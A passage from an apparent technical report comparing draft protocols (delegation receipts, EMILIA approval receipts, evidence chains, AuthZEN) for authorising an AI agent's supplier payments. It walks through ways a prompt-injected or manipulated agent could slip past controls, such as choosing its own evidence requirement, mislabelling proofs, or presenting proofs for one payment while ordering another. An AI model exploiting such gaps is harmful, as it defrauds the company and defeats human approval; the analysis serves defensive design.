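Suppose the agent has taken more than 50 actions and now contacts an external domain for the first time. The raw score is 15 + 15 = 30. If trust is 30 or above, the final score is also 30 and the action goes ahead. If trust is 25, the final score is 30 × 1.75 = 52.5, so the action needs approval.

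Another passage in the draft gives the multiplier without the condition that trust be below 30. At a trust score of 60, a developer following that passage would calculate 30 × 1.4 = 42 and ask for approval, while one following the pseudocode would allow the same action without approval.

In practice, trust will rarely fall far enough for the multiplier to matter. A detected prompt injection has a severity of 0.8, and the default decay rate is 1, so each detection lowers trust by 0.8 points. Without recovery, the score changes as follows.

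| Detected injections | Trust score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | None |
| 87 | 30.4 | None |
| 88 | 29.6 | The multiplier applies |
| 113 | 9.6 | The verifier blocks every action |

The effect is probably so small because the severity weights run from 0 to 1 while the trust score runs from 0 to 100. A company can change the decay rate. At a rate of 20, each detected injection would lower the trust score by 16 points, and the fifth would bring it down to 20.

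A single detection can still trigger approval in another way, because it adds 40 points to the raw score and the approval threshold is 40. But the draft raises both thresholds by 10 for data that the verifier classifies as public, so a raw score of 40 is then too low to require approval. Public data includes everything that isn't on the draft's lists of sensitive items, and these lists don't mention bank account numbers. A payment order that contains only a supplier's name, account and amount might therefore count as public, even if it came from an invoice with planted instructions. The manufacturer should classify payment orders as confidential.

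A second counter stops an agent from keeping its trust up by alternating bad actions with good ones. It starts at 100, anomalies and elapsed time reduce it, and nothing restores it. The session ends permanently when the counter reaches 10. At the default rate, elapsed time alone removes 90 points in 25 hours, which is also the maximum length of a session.

None of these scores depends on the amount or the payee. A first payment of €40,000 in a clean session scores no higher than one of €40, so the risk score can't replace the manufacturer's rule about managers. A high score requires approval, but the draft doesn't specify who should give it.

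### Resuming the checks after an approval

In Nelson's text, the risk calculation runs last, after the receipt has passed all the other checks, but in the pseudocode it is check 9. If the action needs approval, the function returns "REQUIRE_APPROVAL" before running checks 10 to 15.

If the developer treats the person's approval as final, the agent skips those six checks. Suppose planted text in an invoice raises the risk score and the clerk approves the payment without noticing anything odd. Check 13 never runs, though it might have refused the payment because the instruction came from an untrusted document.

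An implementer therefore has to run the remaining checks after the approval, which requires changing the pseudocode. The function has no input for an existing approval, so calling it again produces the same risk score and the same request for approval. The following sequence would work.

1. Run every check except the risk calculation, and refuse the action if one fails.
2. Calculate the risk. If the result is "BLOCK", refuse the action.
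3. If the result is "REQUIRE_APPROVAL", ask the right person and tie the answer to this exact action.
4. Just before the action, run the first set of checks again, since somebody may have revoked the receipt in the meantime.
5. Calculate the risk again. The approval can satisfy "REQUIRE_APPROVAL" but not "BLOCK".

Check 10, the replay check, would make the second round of this sequence fail, because in the pseudocode it rejects a receipt that the agent has already presented in the same session. Taken literally, it would also limit a delegation receipt to one action per session, which can't be the intention. Elsewhere, Nelson describes the check as blocking only simultaneous use. The simplest fix is to give each action its own random number and reject repeats of that number instead of repeats of the receipt.

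### An approval receipt for one payment

The EMILIA Protocol starts from one proposed action. In the payment case, an approval service coordinates the process, and the bank decides whether to pay.

1. The agent proposes the payment. The service describes it in a standard format that includes the amount, the currency, the payee's account and the company's policy, and hashes the description to produce an action digest.
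2. The bank, or another component that the bank trusts, issues a random identifier for this approval request.
3. The service prepares a document for each eligible manager to sign.
4. The manager's device displays the payment, using the same data that the service hashed. The manager confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs.
5. The service sends the bank a bundle containing the payment description, the documents and the signatures.
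6. The bank verifies the bundle. If the agent's token and all other conditions also hold, it marks the approval as used and makes the payment.
7. The service assembles the final receipt, which adds the record of use and proof that a log contains the receipt. An auditor can verify it without contacting the service.

The document that the manager signs contains these main fields.

| Field | Value for the supplier payment | Purpose |
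|---|---|---|
| "action_hash" | The action digest | Fixes the amount, payee and account |
| "policy_hash" | A hash of the company's payment policy | Identifies the exact version of the rule |
| "initiator" | The payment agent | Identifies who must not approve |
| "approver" | The manager's identifier | Identifies whose key must sign |
| "audience" | The bank's payment service | Prevents use at another service |
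| "authorization_instance" | The bank's random identifier | Ties all signatures to one request |
| "required_approvals" | 1 | States how many approvers must sign |
| "expires_at" | 24 hours after issue | Limits how long the approval lasts |

If the agent changes the amount or the account, the action digest changes and the manager's signature no longer matches. The bank must also evaluate the current policy for itself and compare the policy's hash with the signed hash. The policy belongs to the manufacturer, so the bank needs a way to obtain it.

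The bank's verification has three possible results. "SATISFIED" means the evidence is good, although Schrock leaves the decision to pay to whoever is responsible for authorisation. "REFUSE" means something doesn't match. "INDETERMINATE" means the bank couldn't obtain something it needed, such as the current policy. The bank must not treat this result as a pass.

Payments above €100,000 need approval from two managers. For example, the service can prepare documents for all five managers on the list, and the bank accepts the bundle once any two have signed. Both signed documents must contain the same random identifier from the bank. Without this rule, someone could combine one manager's signature from an abandoned request with another's from a later request for the same payment.

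The protocol enforces separation of duties by forbidding the initiator to approve. Here the initiator is the agent, so the basic rule doesn't exclude the clerk for whom the agent acts. The bank must also check that the proposed approvers match the set that current policy selects, so the manufacturer can apply its own exclusions in that policy.

Each approval works only once, but the manufacturer could still pay the same invoice twice under two approvals. The payment description includes the time of the request, so two requests for one invoice produce different digests. If the agent opens a new request after a manager has signed a refusal, the new request also has a different digest, so the refusal doesn't match it. The manufacturer should therefore track approvals and refusals by supplier and invoice number as well as by digest.

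### What an approval receipt proves

| A valid receipt shows that | It does not show that |
|---|---|
| The key enrolled for this approver signed this exact payment | The key's holder is the person in the company's records |
| The device checked a fingerprint or PIN, if it held the key | The manager read or understood the payment |
| The signed data contained €40,000 and this account | The screen displayed the same amount and account |
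| The agent did not approve its own request, and any two approvers have different identifiers | The approvers acted independently, or one person doesn't control both identifiers |
| The bank used the approval once in its own records | No other system with separate records used it |
| The key was valid when the service issued the request | The key is still valid today |
| The service recorded the approval as used | The supplier received the money |

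Schrock has narrowed the protocol's claims about identity. The first version, from June 2026, described the receipt as binding "a named, accountable human approver" to an action. The August version refers to an enrolled approver key and leaves identifying the key's owner to the company's directory.

Control of that directory therefore matters as much as the signature. An approval service that has sole control of the directory can enrol its own key under the manager's name, even though it can't forge the manager's signature. Schrock requires the company to sign the directory with its own key. If the company lets the service run the directory, a company administrator or several existing approvers must confirm each new key.

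How the manager's key is stored also affects how strong the evidence is. A phone or security key can make the key hard to copy, and Schrock recommends requiring this for high-value approvals. Software on the manager's computer protects the key less well. The draft also covers older systems in which the approval service holds the key and signs on the manager's behalf, so a receipt proves only that the service reported that the manager approved.

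A thief who obtains the manager's key can sign a payment and backdate it. The signature alone can't show whether it was made before or after the theft. Evidence that it was made before has to come from outside the receipt, for example from a log entry that another party accepted before the theft.

The protocol has been tested more than most of the drafts here. Schrock describes a formal model in which ten security properties hold, including the rule that an agent can't approve its own request. When the modellers removed the single-use step, the checking tool found a way to use one receipt twice. The model assumes that signatures are unbreakable, and it doesn't cover the internal workings of the manager's device or collusion between approvers. A separately written verifier passed 164 test cases in July 2026. The bundle that the bank checks before paying dates only from August. So far one verifier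 supports it, and the 27 test cases for it come from the same project.

### Permission in advance and approval of one action

The two receipts answer different questions about the €40,000 payment.

| | Delegation receipt (Nelson) | Approval receipt (Schrock) |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The user, here the clerk | Each approver, here a finance manager |
| When | Before the agent starts work | After the agent proposes the payment and before the bank makes it |
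| What the signature covers | Kinds of action on named resources | One payment, with its amount and account |
| How often the agent can use it | Repeatedly, until it expires or someone revokes it | Once |
| Link to the approval policy | None | A hash of the exact version |
| Link to the vendor's instructions | A hash of the full text | None |

The delegation receipt lets the agent pay small invoices all week without interrupting anyone, but only the approval receipt can show that a manager's key signed for a particular invoice. Schrock says the protocol is only for infrequent, high-risk actions.

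A micro-receipt covers a single action, as an approval receipt does, but it extends the clerk's own delegation. It names no separate approver, policy version or receiving service, and it has no rule for counting several signatures. If the manufacturer accepted micro-receipts as approvals, the clerk could approve the €40,000 payment even though the company's policy forbids the clerk from approving it.

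### Receipts that record a chain of agents

Two other drafts use signed records mainly to reconstruct who passed work to whom. Neither shows that a manager approved a payment.

*Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) defines a token that travels with a task. The token identifies the person who authorised the task, describes the task in ordinary language and gains a signed entry each time one agent hands work to another. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can verify the token offline.

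The issuer signs the token on the person's behalf. If the vendor is the issuer, the token shows what the vendor recorded about the clerk, whereas Nelson's receipt contains the clerk's own signature. In the current version, the issuer also uses its key to sign the entries for each agent, so they are not independent statements by the agents. Software can verify the signature on a description such as "Analyze Q1 sales data and report", but it can't reliably determine which actions the description permits. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) therefore says the protocol provides "the record, not the enforcement".

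The paper also says that removing any entry makes verification fail. The newer draft more carefully treats a missing last entry as a separate problem. If someone cuts off the end of the chain, the remaining signatures are still valid, so an auditor can't assume that the last agent in the token was the one that acted.

Without receipts, a bank has to trust the latest authorisation server's account of earlier agents. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses this problem. Each server that adds an agent to the token signs a receipt for that step and includes a hash of the previous receipt. If the payment agent's server and the foreign-currency agent's server belong to different companies, the bank can check each step against the server that recorded it.

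These receipts are most useful when several organisations issue tokens. Within one company, the signature on the latest token already provides much the same assurance. McGuinness calls the receipts "historical provenance, not authority transfer", so the bank must still judge the payment by the current token and policy. The receipts also offer no protection if the server that issues the latest token is compromised.

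### Versions in early December 2026

All four protocols are individual drafts.

| Draft | Latest version found | Lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation Receipt Protocol (Nelson) | -10, June 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| EMILIA authorization receipts (Schrock) | -12, August 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| Human Delegation Provenance (Dalugoda) | -01, August 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| OAuth Actor Receipts (McGuinness) | -00, July 2026 | 5 January 2027 |

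Schrock's draft has changed the fastest, with thirteen numbered versions between June and mid-August. Version -11 added the "audience" field and the format of the bundle that the bank checks before it pays. Software that follows version -10 can still produce a record for auditors, but that version doesn't define how to give the bank the manager's approval before the payment goes through.

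## Mapping one approval rule across the formats

A €250,000 payment order may reach the bank with three descriptions of the payment: an OAuth structured request, the clerk's delegation receipt and an approval receipt from two managers. None of them contains the manufacturer's whole approval rule, so the manufacturer and the bank have to work out which parts of the rule each format carries and which parts another component must check.

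### A mapping procedure

1. Split the rule into elements that software can test separately.
2. For each element, find the field in each format that could hold it.
3. Check whether a standard recipient would refuse the payment if the value in that field were wrong.
4. Assign every element that no format carries to a component that can check it, usually the company's decision point.
5. Take a valid payment, change one fact at a time, and confirm that some component refuses each altered version.

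Step 3 marks whether a format carries each element exactly, by local convention, or not at all. If the format, or the bank's published payment type, fixes the meaning of the field and a standard recipient has to check it, the format carries the element exactly. If the format has room for the element but the company and the bank have to agree on what the entry means, it carries the element by local convention. Otherwise, it does not carry the element.

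A field doesn't count as support for the approval rule if recipients ignore it. Nelson's delegation receipts have an optional "metadata" object, covered by the signature, that could hold a list of managers or a limit of €10,000. But verifiers must ignore metadata they don't recognise, so a standard verifier would accept a payment that exceeded the limit. The "constraints" object doesn't count either, for the same reason.

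| Element of the rule | OAuth structured request | Delegation receipt | Approval receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action class: a payment to a supplier | Exactly | Local convention: "write" on a resource the company names | Exactly |
| Amount and payee's account | Exactly | Not carried | Exactly |
| Thresholds of €10,000 and €100,000 | Not carried | Local convention: separate resources for small and large payments | Exactly, through the policy's hash |
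| Number of approvers | Local convention: an extra field in the bank's type | Not carried | Exactly |
| Who may approve | Local convention: an extra field | Not carried | Exactly |
| Who may not approve | Local convention: an extra field | Not carried | Exactly for the agent; local convention for the clerk and others |
| What the approver must see | Local convention | Not carried | Local convention: an optional hash of the display |
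| 24-hour limit on an approval | Local convention: an extra field | Not carried | Exactly |
| One use per approval | Local convention: an identifier the bank records | Not carried | Exactly, within the bank's own records |
| Batch with a fixed list of payees | Exactly: one object per payment | Not carried | Local convention: an action type for batches |
| Supplier's status and 24-hour total | Not carried | Not carried | Not carried |
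| New manager after four hours | Not carried | Not carried | Not carried |

"Exactly" in the OAuth column applies to one bank at a time, because each bank can define its own payment type. The delegation receipt has no exact entries because it covers kinds of work rather than the individual payments the rule is about. Even the action class depends on a name the company chose, because the protocol's operations (read, write, execute, delete and delegate) don't include paying. The supplier's status and the running total come from company records. The agent could copy them into an extra field, but the bank couldn't check them there.

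### The €250,000 payment

The supplier is known, so the decision point requires two approvers. The structured request holds the amount, both accounts and the invoice number. The delegation receipt permits "write" on "supplier-payments", which would also cover a payment of €40.

Splitting that resource into small and large payments could impose a limit, but it would not reproduce the threshold because it can't send a payment to a manager. If the clerk's receipt covered only small payments, the verifier would refuse the €250,000 order even with both managers' approval. If the receipt also covered large payments, the order would pass without any manager's approval.

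The approval receipt covers most of the rule because both managers sign the payment's digest and the policy's hash. Step 5 of the procedure shows what the other components add.

| Change to the valid payment | What refuses it |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the amount or the payee's account | The comparison with the structured request, and the action digest |
| One manager signs twice | The check for different approvers in the approval receipt |
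| One signature comes from an abandoned request | The request identifier in the approval receipt |
| One approver entered the supplier's details | Only the company's policy, when it selects the approvers |
| The vendor changes the agent's instructions | Only the delegation receipt |
| The company has already paid this invoice | Only the company's payment ledger |

### One description and one digest

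The bank must also establish that the proofs concern the same payment. Each format can hash its own description of the payment, but field names and layout differ between formats, so the hashes differ even when the payment is the same. *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026), a companion to the approval receipt draft, defines a common description and a hash of it.

1. Software writes the payment as a typed object with every field that the type requires.
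2. It puts the object in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces.
3. It hashes the result with SHA-256.
4. It joins the digest to the name of the action type and the method, so that others can repeat the calculation.

With the draft's own payment type, the object for the €250,000 payment would look like this.

```json
{
  "action_type": "payment.release.1",
  "amount": "250000.00",
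  "currency": "EUR",
  "beneficiary_account": "sha256:...",
  "payment_instruction_id": "2026-1204"
}
```

The required fields matter because a digest can cover too little. Schrock gives the example of an object that contains only the action "wire". Its digest is valid but matches every wire transfer, whatever the amount or payee. Amounts are text because programming languages format decimal numbers differently. As in structured requests, "250000.00" and "250000.0" don't match, so the issuer has to choose one form before hashing, and nobody may change it afterwards.

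The draft's type has no required field for the paying account, which it covers only indirectly, through the payment instruction's identifier. The manufacturer and the bank can define their own type that requires both accounts and the invoice number, as long as they use exactly the same definition.

Existing formats don't produce this object by themselves, so the bank needs a mapping profile for each one. A profile is a list of rules for translating one format into the common description. It can copy a value, hash text or hash a structured value, but it can't convert currencies or round amounts. The manufacturer's two profiles might contain these rules.

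| Common description | From the OAuth structured request | From the approval receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Copy the amount | Copy the amount |
| Currency | Copy the currency | Copy the currency |
| Payee's account | Hash the account number | Copy the existing hash |
| Paying account | Hash the account number | Copy a hash that the company adds |
| Invoice | Copy the invoice number | Copy a number that the company adds |

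Schrock lets approval receipts carry sensitive values as salted hashes, which mix in extra data to make the value harder to guess. But a salted hash of the payee's account number won't match the plain hash from the structured request, so the bank would refuse a properly approved payment. The company therefore has to use plain hashes here, although someone with a list of likely account numbers could then test them against the hash.

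### Why an uncertain match is not a match

The bank first verifies each proof under the rules of its format and maps only fields protected by the proof's signature or an equivalent. Comparing the descriptions then has three possible results: equivalent under the chosen profiles, not equivalent, or indeterminate. The result is indeterminate if, for example, a profile is missing, a required field is absent, or the bank had not approved that exact profile in advance. Schrock forbids treating an indeterminate result as a match.

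Matching digests show only that the fields left after the mapping are equal. Suppose a profile drops the payee's account. The managers have approved a payment of €250,000 to the supplier's usual account, but a manipulated agent orders the same sum to be paid to a fraudster's account. After the mapping, both descriptions contain only the amount, the currency and the invoice number, so the digests match and the bank pays the fraudster.

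Without a profile, the bank has no comparison to rely on. If it treated a missing profile as a match, an attacker could avoid the check by presenting proof in an unfamiliar format. The strict rule can delay genuine payments until somebody writes the profile, but that delay costs the manufacturer far less than a misdirected €250,000.

Software can confirm that a profile covers every field on its list of important fields, but not that the list is complete, so people at the bank and the company need to review the list.

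Small differences have already caused failures. Schrock reports that two adapters from one project hashed the same tool call under different field names, and one also hashed an extra value. Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT-CAID*, defines a separate identifier for the same purpose and warns that home-made versions would "disagree silently". Schrock's draft forbids comparing identifiers from different schemes, since they can differ even when the action is the same.

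The bank must also calculate the digest from the order it is about to execute. If it used a digest supplied by the agent, the agent could present a consistent set of proofs for one payment and order another.

### Checking the proofs together

*Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026), an individual draft, defines a container for several proofs about one action and a procedure for evaluating them. Version 00 appeared in June 2026. Version 05, the latest found, is dated 3 August 2026 and expires on 4 February 2027 unless renewed.

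In version 00, the container holds a description of the action, a list of components and a requirement, such as "ep-quorum AND policy-permit". Each component has a type and contains one proof. "ep-quorum" means approval by several people, and "policy-permit" means a signed record that a policy allowed the action. The bank evaluates the container as follows.

1. It refuses a container that lacks a required part.
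2. It calculates the digest of the action in the container. If the container also states a digest, the two must agree.
3. It passes each component to a verifier for that type, which returns whether the proof is valid and which action digest it covers.
4. It counts a component only if the proof is valid and its digest equals the one from step 2.
5. It evaluates the requirement, using the components that counted, and returns "ALLOW" or "DENY". Any unexpected error leads to "DENY".

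Step 4 prevents someone from combining a permit for one payment with an approval for another. The other steps have several weaknesses, which later versions only partly fix.

| Weakness in version 00 | Version 02 (6 July) | Version 05 (3 August) |
|---|---|---|
| The presenter supplies the requirement | Partly fixed | Fixed |
| The presenter's labels count as component types | Remains | Fixed |
| The bank need not compare the action with its actual order | Remains | Fixed |
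| A refusal cannot veto | Remains | Remains in the grammar; status checks can help |
| Readers can mistake the order of AND and OR | Clearer wording | Clearer wording, but familiar symbols add a new risk |

### Who sets the requirement

The agent, or a service working for it, presents the container, so in version 00 it also chooses the test that the container's proofs must pass. An agent without any manager's approval could set the requirement to "delegation", include a delegation proof that the bank's verifier accepts, and receive "ALLOW" for €250,000.

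In Schrock's version 02, the bank can supply its own requirement, which overrides the one in the container. If the bank supplies none, the procedure still uses the presenter's. A configuration mistake at the bank would bring back the original problem, although the result records whose requirement the bank used. Version 05 removes this fallback. The requirement must come from the bank's own configuration, and the evaluation fails if the bank has not set one.

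As version 02 is written, even the bank's own requirement could be met without any human approval. Once a component counts, the procedure accepts its type and also any label it has, although labels are meant for human readers. An agent could label a valid policy permit "ep-quorum", and "ep-quorum AND policy-permit" would then be true. In version 05, labels are for display only.

Versions 00 and 02 also do not require the bank to compare the action in the container with the payment it is about to make, so an agent could present complete proofs for €4,000 and order €250,000. Version 05 requires the bank to compare the container's digest with one it calculates from its own order. A bank whose software is based on an earlier version should add this comparison and its own requirement, and ignore labels.

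Version 05 also replaces "ALLOW" with "SATISFIED", which means only that the evidence meets the bank's requirement. The bank still has to decide whether to pay. The procedure doesn't test whether the person who started the payment also approved it, or whether the approval has already been used, so the bank must check both elsewhere.

### A refusal cannot veto

Suppose three managers receive the request. Two approve, and the third signs a refusal because the invoice looks forged. The two approvals may still make "ep-quorum" true. The bank could define a "refusal" component type, but this would only add another true value to the expression. With only AND and OR, adding a true value can never make a true result false, so no expression in this grammar can represent a veto.

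A NOT operator would not solve the problem by itself, because the agent chooses what goes into the container. If the agent leaves out the refusal, "NOT refusal" will be true. The bank has to look for refusals in a source that the agent doesn't control.

Version 05 still has no NOT, but the bank can require a current, authenticated status for a component type. If the status is revoked, unknown or out of date, the component doesn't count. The manufacturer and the bank could agree that a refusal revokes every approval for the same supplier and invoice. The draft doesn't define this link, so the manufacturer would have to build it. Alternatively, the bank can check the manufacturer's list of refusals after the evidence passes and before paying.

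### AND and OR from left to right

The draft's grammar gives AND and OR equal priority and applies them from left to right. Most programming languages apply AND first, which would give "delegation OR policy-permit AND ep-quorum" a different meaning. Let *D*, *P* and *Q* mean that the delegation, policy permit and human quorum components count.

- Left to right: (*D* or *P*) and *Q*
- Conventional priority: *D* or (*P* and *Q*)

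The first reading always requires the managers' approval, while under the second the delegation alone is enough. The readings give different results whenever *D* is true and *Q* is false, that is, when the agent has the clerk's delegation but not the managers' approval.

Left-to-right reading doesn't make every expression safe, as a different order of the same terms shows.

| Expression | Delegation alone, left to right | Delegation alone, conventional priority |
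|---|---|---|
| delegation OR policy-permit AND ep-quorum | Refused | Passes |
| ep-quorum AND policy-permit OR delegation | Passes | Passes |
| ep-quorum AND (policy-permit OR delegation) | Refused | Refused |

A verifier that wrongly applies AND before OR can be too lenient but never too strict. The correct left-to-right reading applies each AND to everything before it inside the same parentheses, whereas the mistaken reading applies it only to the neighbouring terms. Tests that present only complete sets of proofs would not reveal the mistake, so the bank should also test with each proof missing in turn.

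Version 00 calls the operators "left-associative", but a programmer could easily think that still lets AND take priority over OR. Version 02 rules that out, and version 05 repeats that only parentheses can change the order. But version 05 also accepts the symbols "&&" and "||", and in languages such as JavaScript "&&" takes priority over "||". The manufacturer should put parentheses around every group so that both readings give the same result.

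### Why a delegation receipt needs an adapter

The examples so far assume that the bank has a working verifier for "delegation". In version 00, that verifier must return the digest of the one action the proof authorises. Nelson's receipt contains no such digest. Its identifier is a hash of the receipt itself, and its allowlist describes a class of actions.

The missing digest can't be calculated from the receipt either. Payments of €40 and €250,000 both belong to the class "write" on "supplier-payments", as do payments to any account, so software can't recover a particular payment from its class.

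A developer might write a verifier that checks whether the payment falls within the receipt's scope and then returns the payment's digest. This would make it look as if the clerk had signed for that payment. Version 05 rules out this shortcut for a similar kind of proof, a capability receipt that lets an agent act within fixed limits. The bank must not treat such a receipt as tied to an action "merely because the proposed action falls within its scope". The bank needs a separate record of the particular use.

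An adapter can create an equivalent record for a delegation receipt.

1. The bank calculates the digest of the €250,000 order.
2. The adapter sorts the order into a class and runs Nelson's checks against the clerk's receipt.
3. If the checks pass, the adapter signs a record that contains the receipt's identifier, the payment's digest, the result and the time.
4. The bank verifies the adapter's signature and the receipt it refers to, and takes the digest from the record.

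The record shows that the adapter found this payment within the clerk's delegation, but not that the clerk agreed to the payment. The bank or the manufacturer should run the adapter, because the software vendor would be vouching for its own agent if it did so.

Neither the agent's action log nor the micro-receipt in Nelson's protocol is an adequate substitute. A log entry contains the receipt's hash and a hash of the action's data, but the agent itself signs the entry. A micro-receipt covers one action, but its allowlist has the same format as the one in any other delegation receipt, with no amount or action digest that the standard checks use.

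In Schrock's format, an approval receipt can also identify the delegation the agent relied on. An optional field holds the delegation's format, identifier and hash, and the managers' signatures cover this field. The managers don't vouch for the delegation's validity, so the bank must still verify it.

With an adapter, the bank's requirement under version 05 could look like this. "delegation-check" is the adapter's record, and "approval-bundle" is the managers' signed approval.

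```json
{
  "@version": "EP-AEC-REQUIREMENT-v1",
  "requirement_id": "supplier-payment-approved@1",
  "purpose": "evidence check before payment",
  "expression": "delegation-check AND approval-bundle",
  "freshness_sec": {"approval-bundle": 86400},
  "status_required": ["approval-bundle"]
}
```

The expression can't refer to the amount, so the company's decision point has to signal to the bank when this requirement applies. For a payment that needs no approver, the bank would use "delegation-check" alone. The bank can use the full expression whether a payment needs one approver or two, because the bundle's verifier checks the number of signatures against current policy.

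The bank has to define both component types. The draft's built-in type for a single approval, "ep-receipt", accepts only the final receipt, which the approval service assembles after the bank has used the approval. Version 05 cites a revision of the receipt draft that predates the format for the bundle the bank checks before paying.

The manufacturer could also leave the delegation receipt out of the container. The bank would check the token and the delegation separately, use the container for the approval and any policy permit, and pay only if every check passed. This avoids the adapter's extra signature and record format, but auditors could not tell from the container whether the payment fell within the clerk's delegation. The bank would have to record the result of the delegation check in its own log under the same action digest.

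## Choosing which layer makes the final decision

The bank may hold a valid token, a clerk's delegation and a manager's approval for the same payment, and still not know who or what makes the final decision. That decision involves four powers, which a company can give to different people and components, so writing "the authorisation server decides" in a design document doesn't establish who or what holds each power.

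### Four powers

| Power | What it involves | Holder in the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Choosing the thresholds, the approvers and the exclusions | The finance director |
| Judging a case | Working out whether one payment meets the rule | The company's decision point |
| Supplying evidence | Providing the facts and approvals that the judgement depends on | The clerk, the managers and the company's records |
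| Stopping the action | Refusing to carry out the payment | The bank's payment service |

A manager uses judgement when reading an invoice, but the decision point treats the manager's answer as evidence. It has to reject the approval if the same manager also entered the supplier's details, however carefully they read the invoice.

Having one of these powers doesn't give a party the others. The bank can stop any payment, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the manufacturer's approvers. The clerk can sign a delegation but can't raise the €10,000 threshold. The software vendor should neither set the rule nor judge a payment, since the rule is partly there to guard against faults in the vendor's agent.

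The authorisation server, a signed receipt, the company's policy engine and the bank's payment service each have some claim to judge the payment.

### The authorisation server

The authorisation server already authenticates the people involved and issues every token, so a rule applied there covers every service that accepts its tokens. AIMS, the working-group draft that Kasselman and colleagues began, gives the authorisation server the final decision on access.

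OAuth specifications describe the inputs to issuing a token in detail but leave the server's decision to local policy, according to *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026). Companies write that policy in vendor-specific rules engines and scripts, which don't carry over to another vendor's server.

Under Gazitt's draft, the authorisation server validates the request itself and then queries a separate decision point about whether to issue the token. The decision point can narrow the token, for example by removing a scope, but can't broaden it or change whom it represents. If the decision has to wait for a manager, the server can use a mechanism from another draft to defer its response, and the agent collects the token later.

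The authorisation server decides once per token, which is often too early to apply a rule about individual payments. Unless each token covers only one payment, an agent can make a second payment with the same token without a new decision.

The amount is also a problem because Gazitt requires the decision to rest on five fields that don't include it: the subject's type and identifier, the action's name, and the resource's type and identifier. An amount can accompany these fields only as advice, and later components have to enforce it. Two decision points could both follow the profile but reach different decisions about a €40,000 payment if one uses the amount and the other ignores it.

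The authorisation server is a good place to decide whether the agent may request payments at all. It can apply the manager rule only if it issues a separate token for each payment and consults a decision point that reads the amount.

### A signed receipt

Nelson requires the agent to abandon an action if any delegation receipt check fails, and allows no runtime parameter, environment variable or operator's flag to override the result. This suits a user who has reason to distrust the vendor, because a vendor that follows the protocol can't push through a refused payment by changing a setting.

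However, the vendor runs the agent that performs these checks, so the veto is dependable only if the bank or another component outside the vendor's control repeats them.

Nelson calls successful verification of a receipt "necessary but not sufficient" for execution, so a receipt that fails verification blocks the payment, but one that passes doesn't release it on its own.

Schrock narrowed the claim made for the approval receipt in drafts of the EMILIA Protocol between July and August 2026.

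| Version | What Schrock wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 06 (6 July) | Called the protocol the "human-authorization apex of the agent stack" and said that an approval works at most once, "globally" |
| 07 | Limited the single-use claim to systems that share one record of used approvals |
| 09 | Aligned the protocol with the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, without treating a confirmation as authorisation |
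| 11 | Defined the bundle of evidence that a service checks before it acts |
| 12 (August) | Stated that "A receipt is evidence, not authorization" and left the decision with the authorisation server |

The change is partly in emphasis. In version 06, Schrock already described the receipt as evidence and said it did not replace the other layers. But the introduction also presented the protocol as the way to decide whether an exact action should happen. A developer who took that literally might have released a payment as soon as the manager's signature passed the checks.

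Version 12 rules this out. Schrock writes that the human evidence "does not freeze or replace" the verifier's own current policy. The acknowledgements credit public discussions of Kasselman and colleagues' draft and of the OAuth transaction challenge with showing the need for portable approval evidence that is neither an OAuth grant nor a final policy verdict.

Schrock's position is compatible with Nelson's. Nelson forbids the operator to override a failed check, while Schrock warns against treating a successful check as permission. The manufacturer can follow both by stopping the payment if the receipt is invalid and sending a valid receipt to the decision point as evidence.

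### The organisation's policy engine

A policy engine is a decision point that evaluates written rules. The manufacturer's own engine is best placed to apply the manager rule, because the company controls the rule and the engine can read the supplier list, the payment ledger and the list of approvers. The OpenID Foundation (2026) similarly treats approval, consent and delegation for agents in general as inputs to a decision, while "policy remains the decision-maker".

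The engine can't stop a bank transfer by itself, so the bank needs a way to consult it. The Authorization API from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group provides one. For the €40,000 payment, the bank's payment service could send this request.

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent",
    "id": "invoices@vendor.example",
    "properties": {"acting_for": "clerk-17"}
  },
  "action": {
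    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "properties": {
      "amount": "40000.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "payee_account": "DE02100100109307118603",
      "invoice": "2026-1187"
    }
  },
  "resource": {"type": "account", "id": "DE40100100103307118608"},
  "context": {"time": "2026-12-08T10:00:00Z"}
}
```

The resource is what the action affects, and the context describes the circumstances. Gazitt and colleagues make the context and all the properties optional, so the bank and the company have to agree on fields such as the amount.

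The engine returns true or false, and if the decision is false, the bank must not pay. The API has no third value for "needs approval", although a response can include reasons or a request for a stronger login, in whatever format the implementer chooses.

A bank that receives "true" with extra information it doesn't understand is allowed but not required to reject the payment. The manufacturer's engine should therefore return "false" until a manager has agreed, never "true, provided that a manager agrees". Gazitt and colleagues also leave authentication of the API's users to other standards and recommend OAuth. The bank must verify that it is connected to the manufacturer's engine, since an impostor could return "true" for every request.

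### From "false" to a manager's approval

*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) extends the API to cover requests that are refused but could be allowed with approval. The AuthZEN group adopted it as a working-group draft in June 2026. For the supplier payment, the engine's first reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reason": "approval_required",
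    "evaluation_id": "eval-7041",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "finance_manager_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-08T10:15:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

1. The bank receives this reply and holds the payment. The "access_request" object tells it that it may ask for approval, and "expires_at" gives the deadline for asking.
2. The bank sends a request to the company's approval service, with the evaluation's identifier.
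3. The approval service returns a task handle, an identifier with which the bank can check progress. The handle remains usable if the bank's software restarts, so the manager can take hours to answer.
4. The manager approves through the company's usual process.
5. The bank sends the payment to the engine again, this time with the approval attached.
6. The engine checks the approval against current policy and replies "true" or "false".

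The engine can still refuse in step 6 despite the manager's earlier approval, for example if the company has since discovered that the supplier's account is fraudulent. The OpenID Foundation illustrates the profile with a similar case, in which an agent attempts a vendor payment above a threshold.

The approval service may use an automated system instead of a person, so the manufacturer would have to configure this template to require a finance manager. The manufacturer would also have to decide how the manager sees the request, because the profile doesn't define an interface for approvers.

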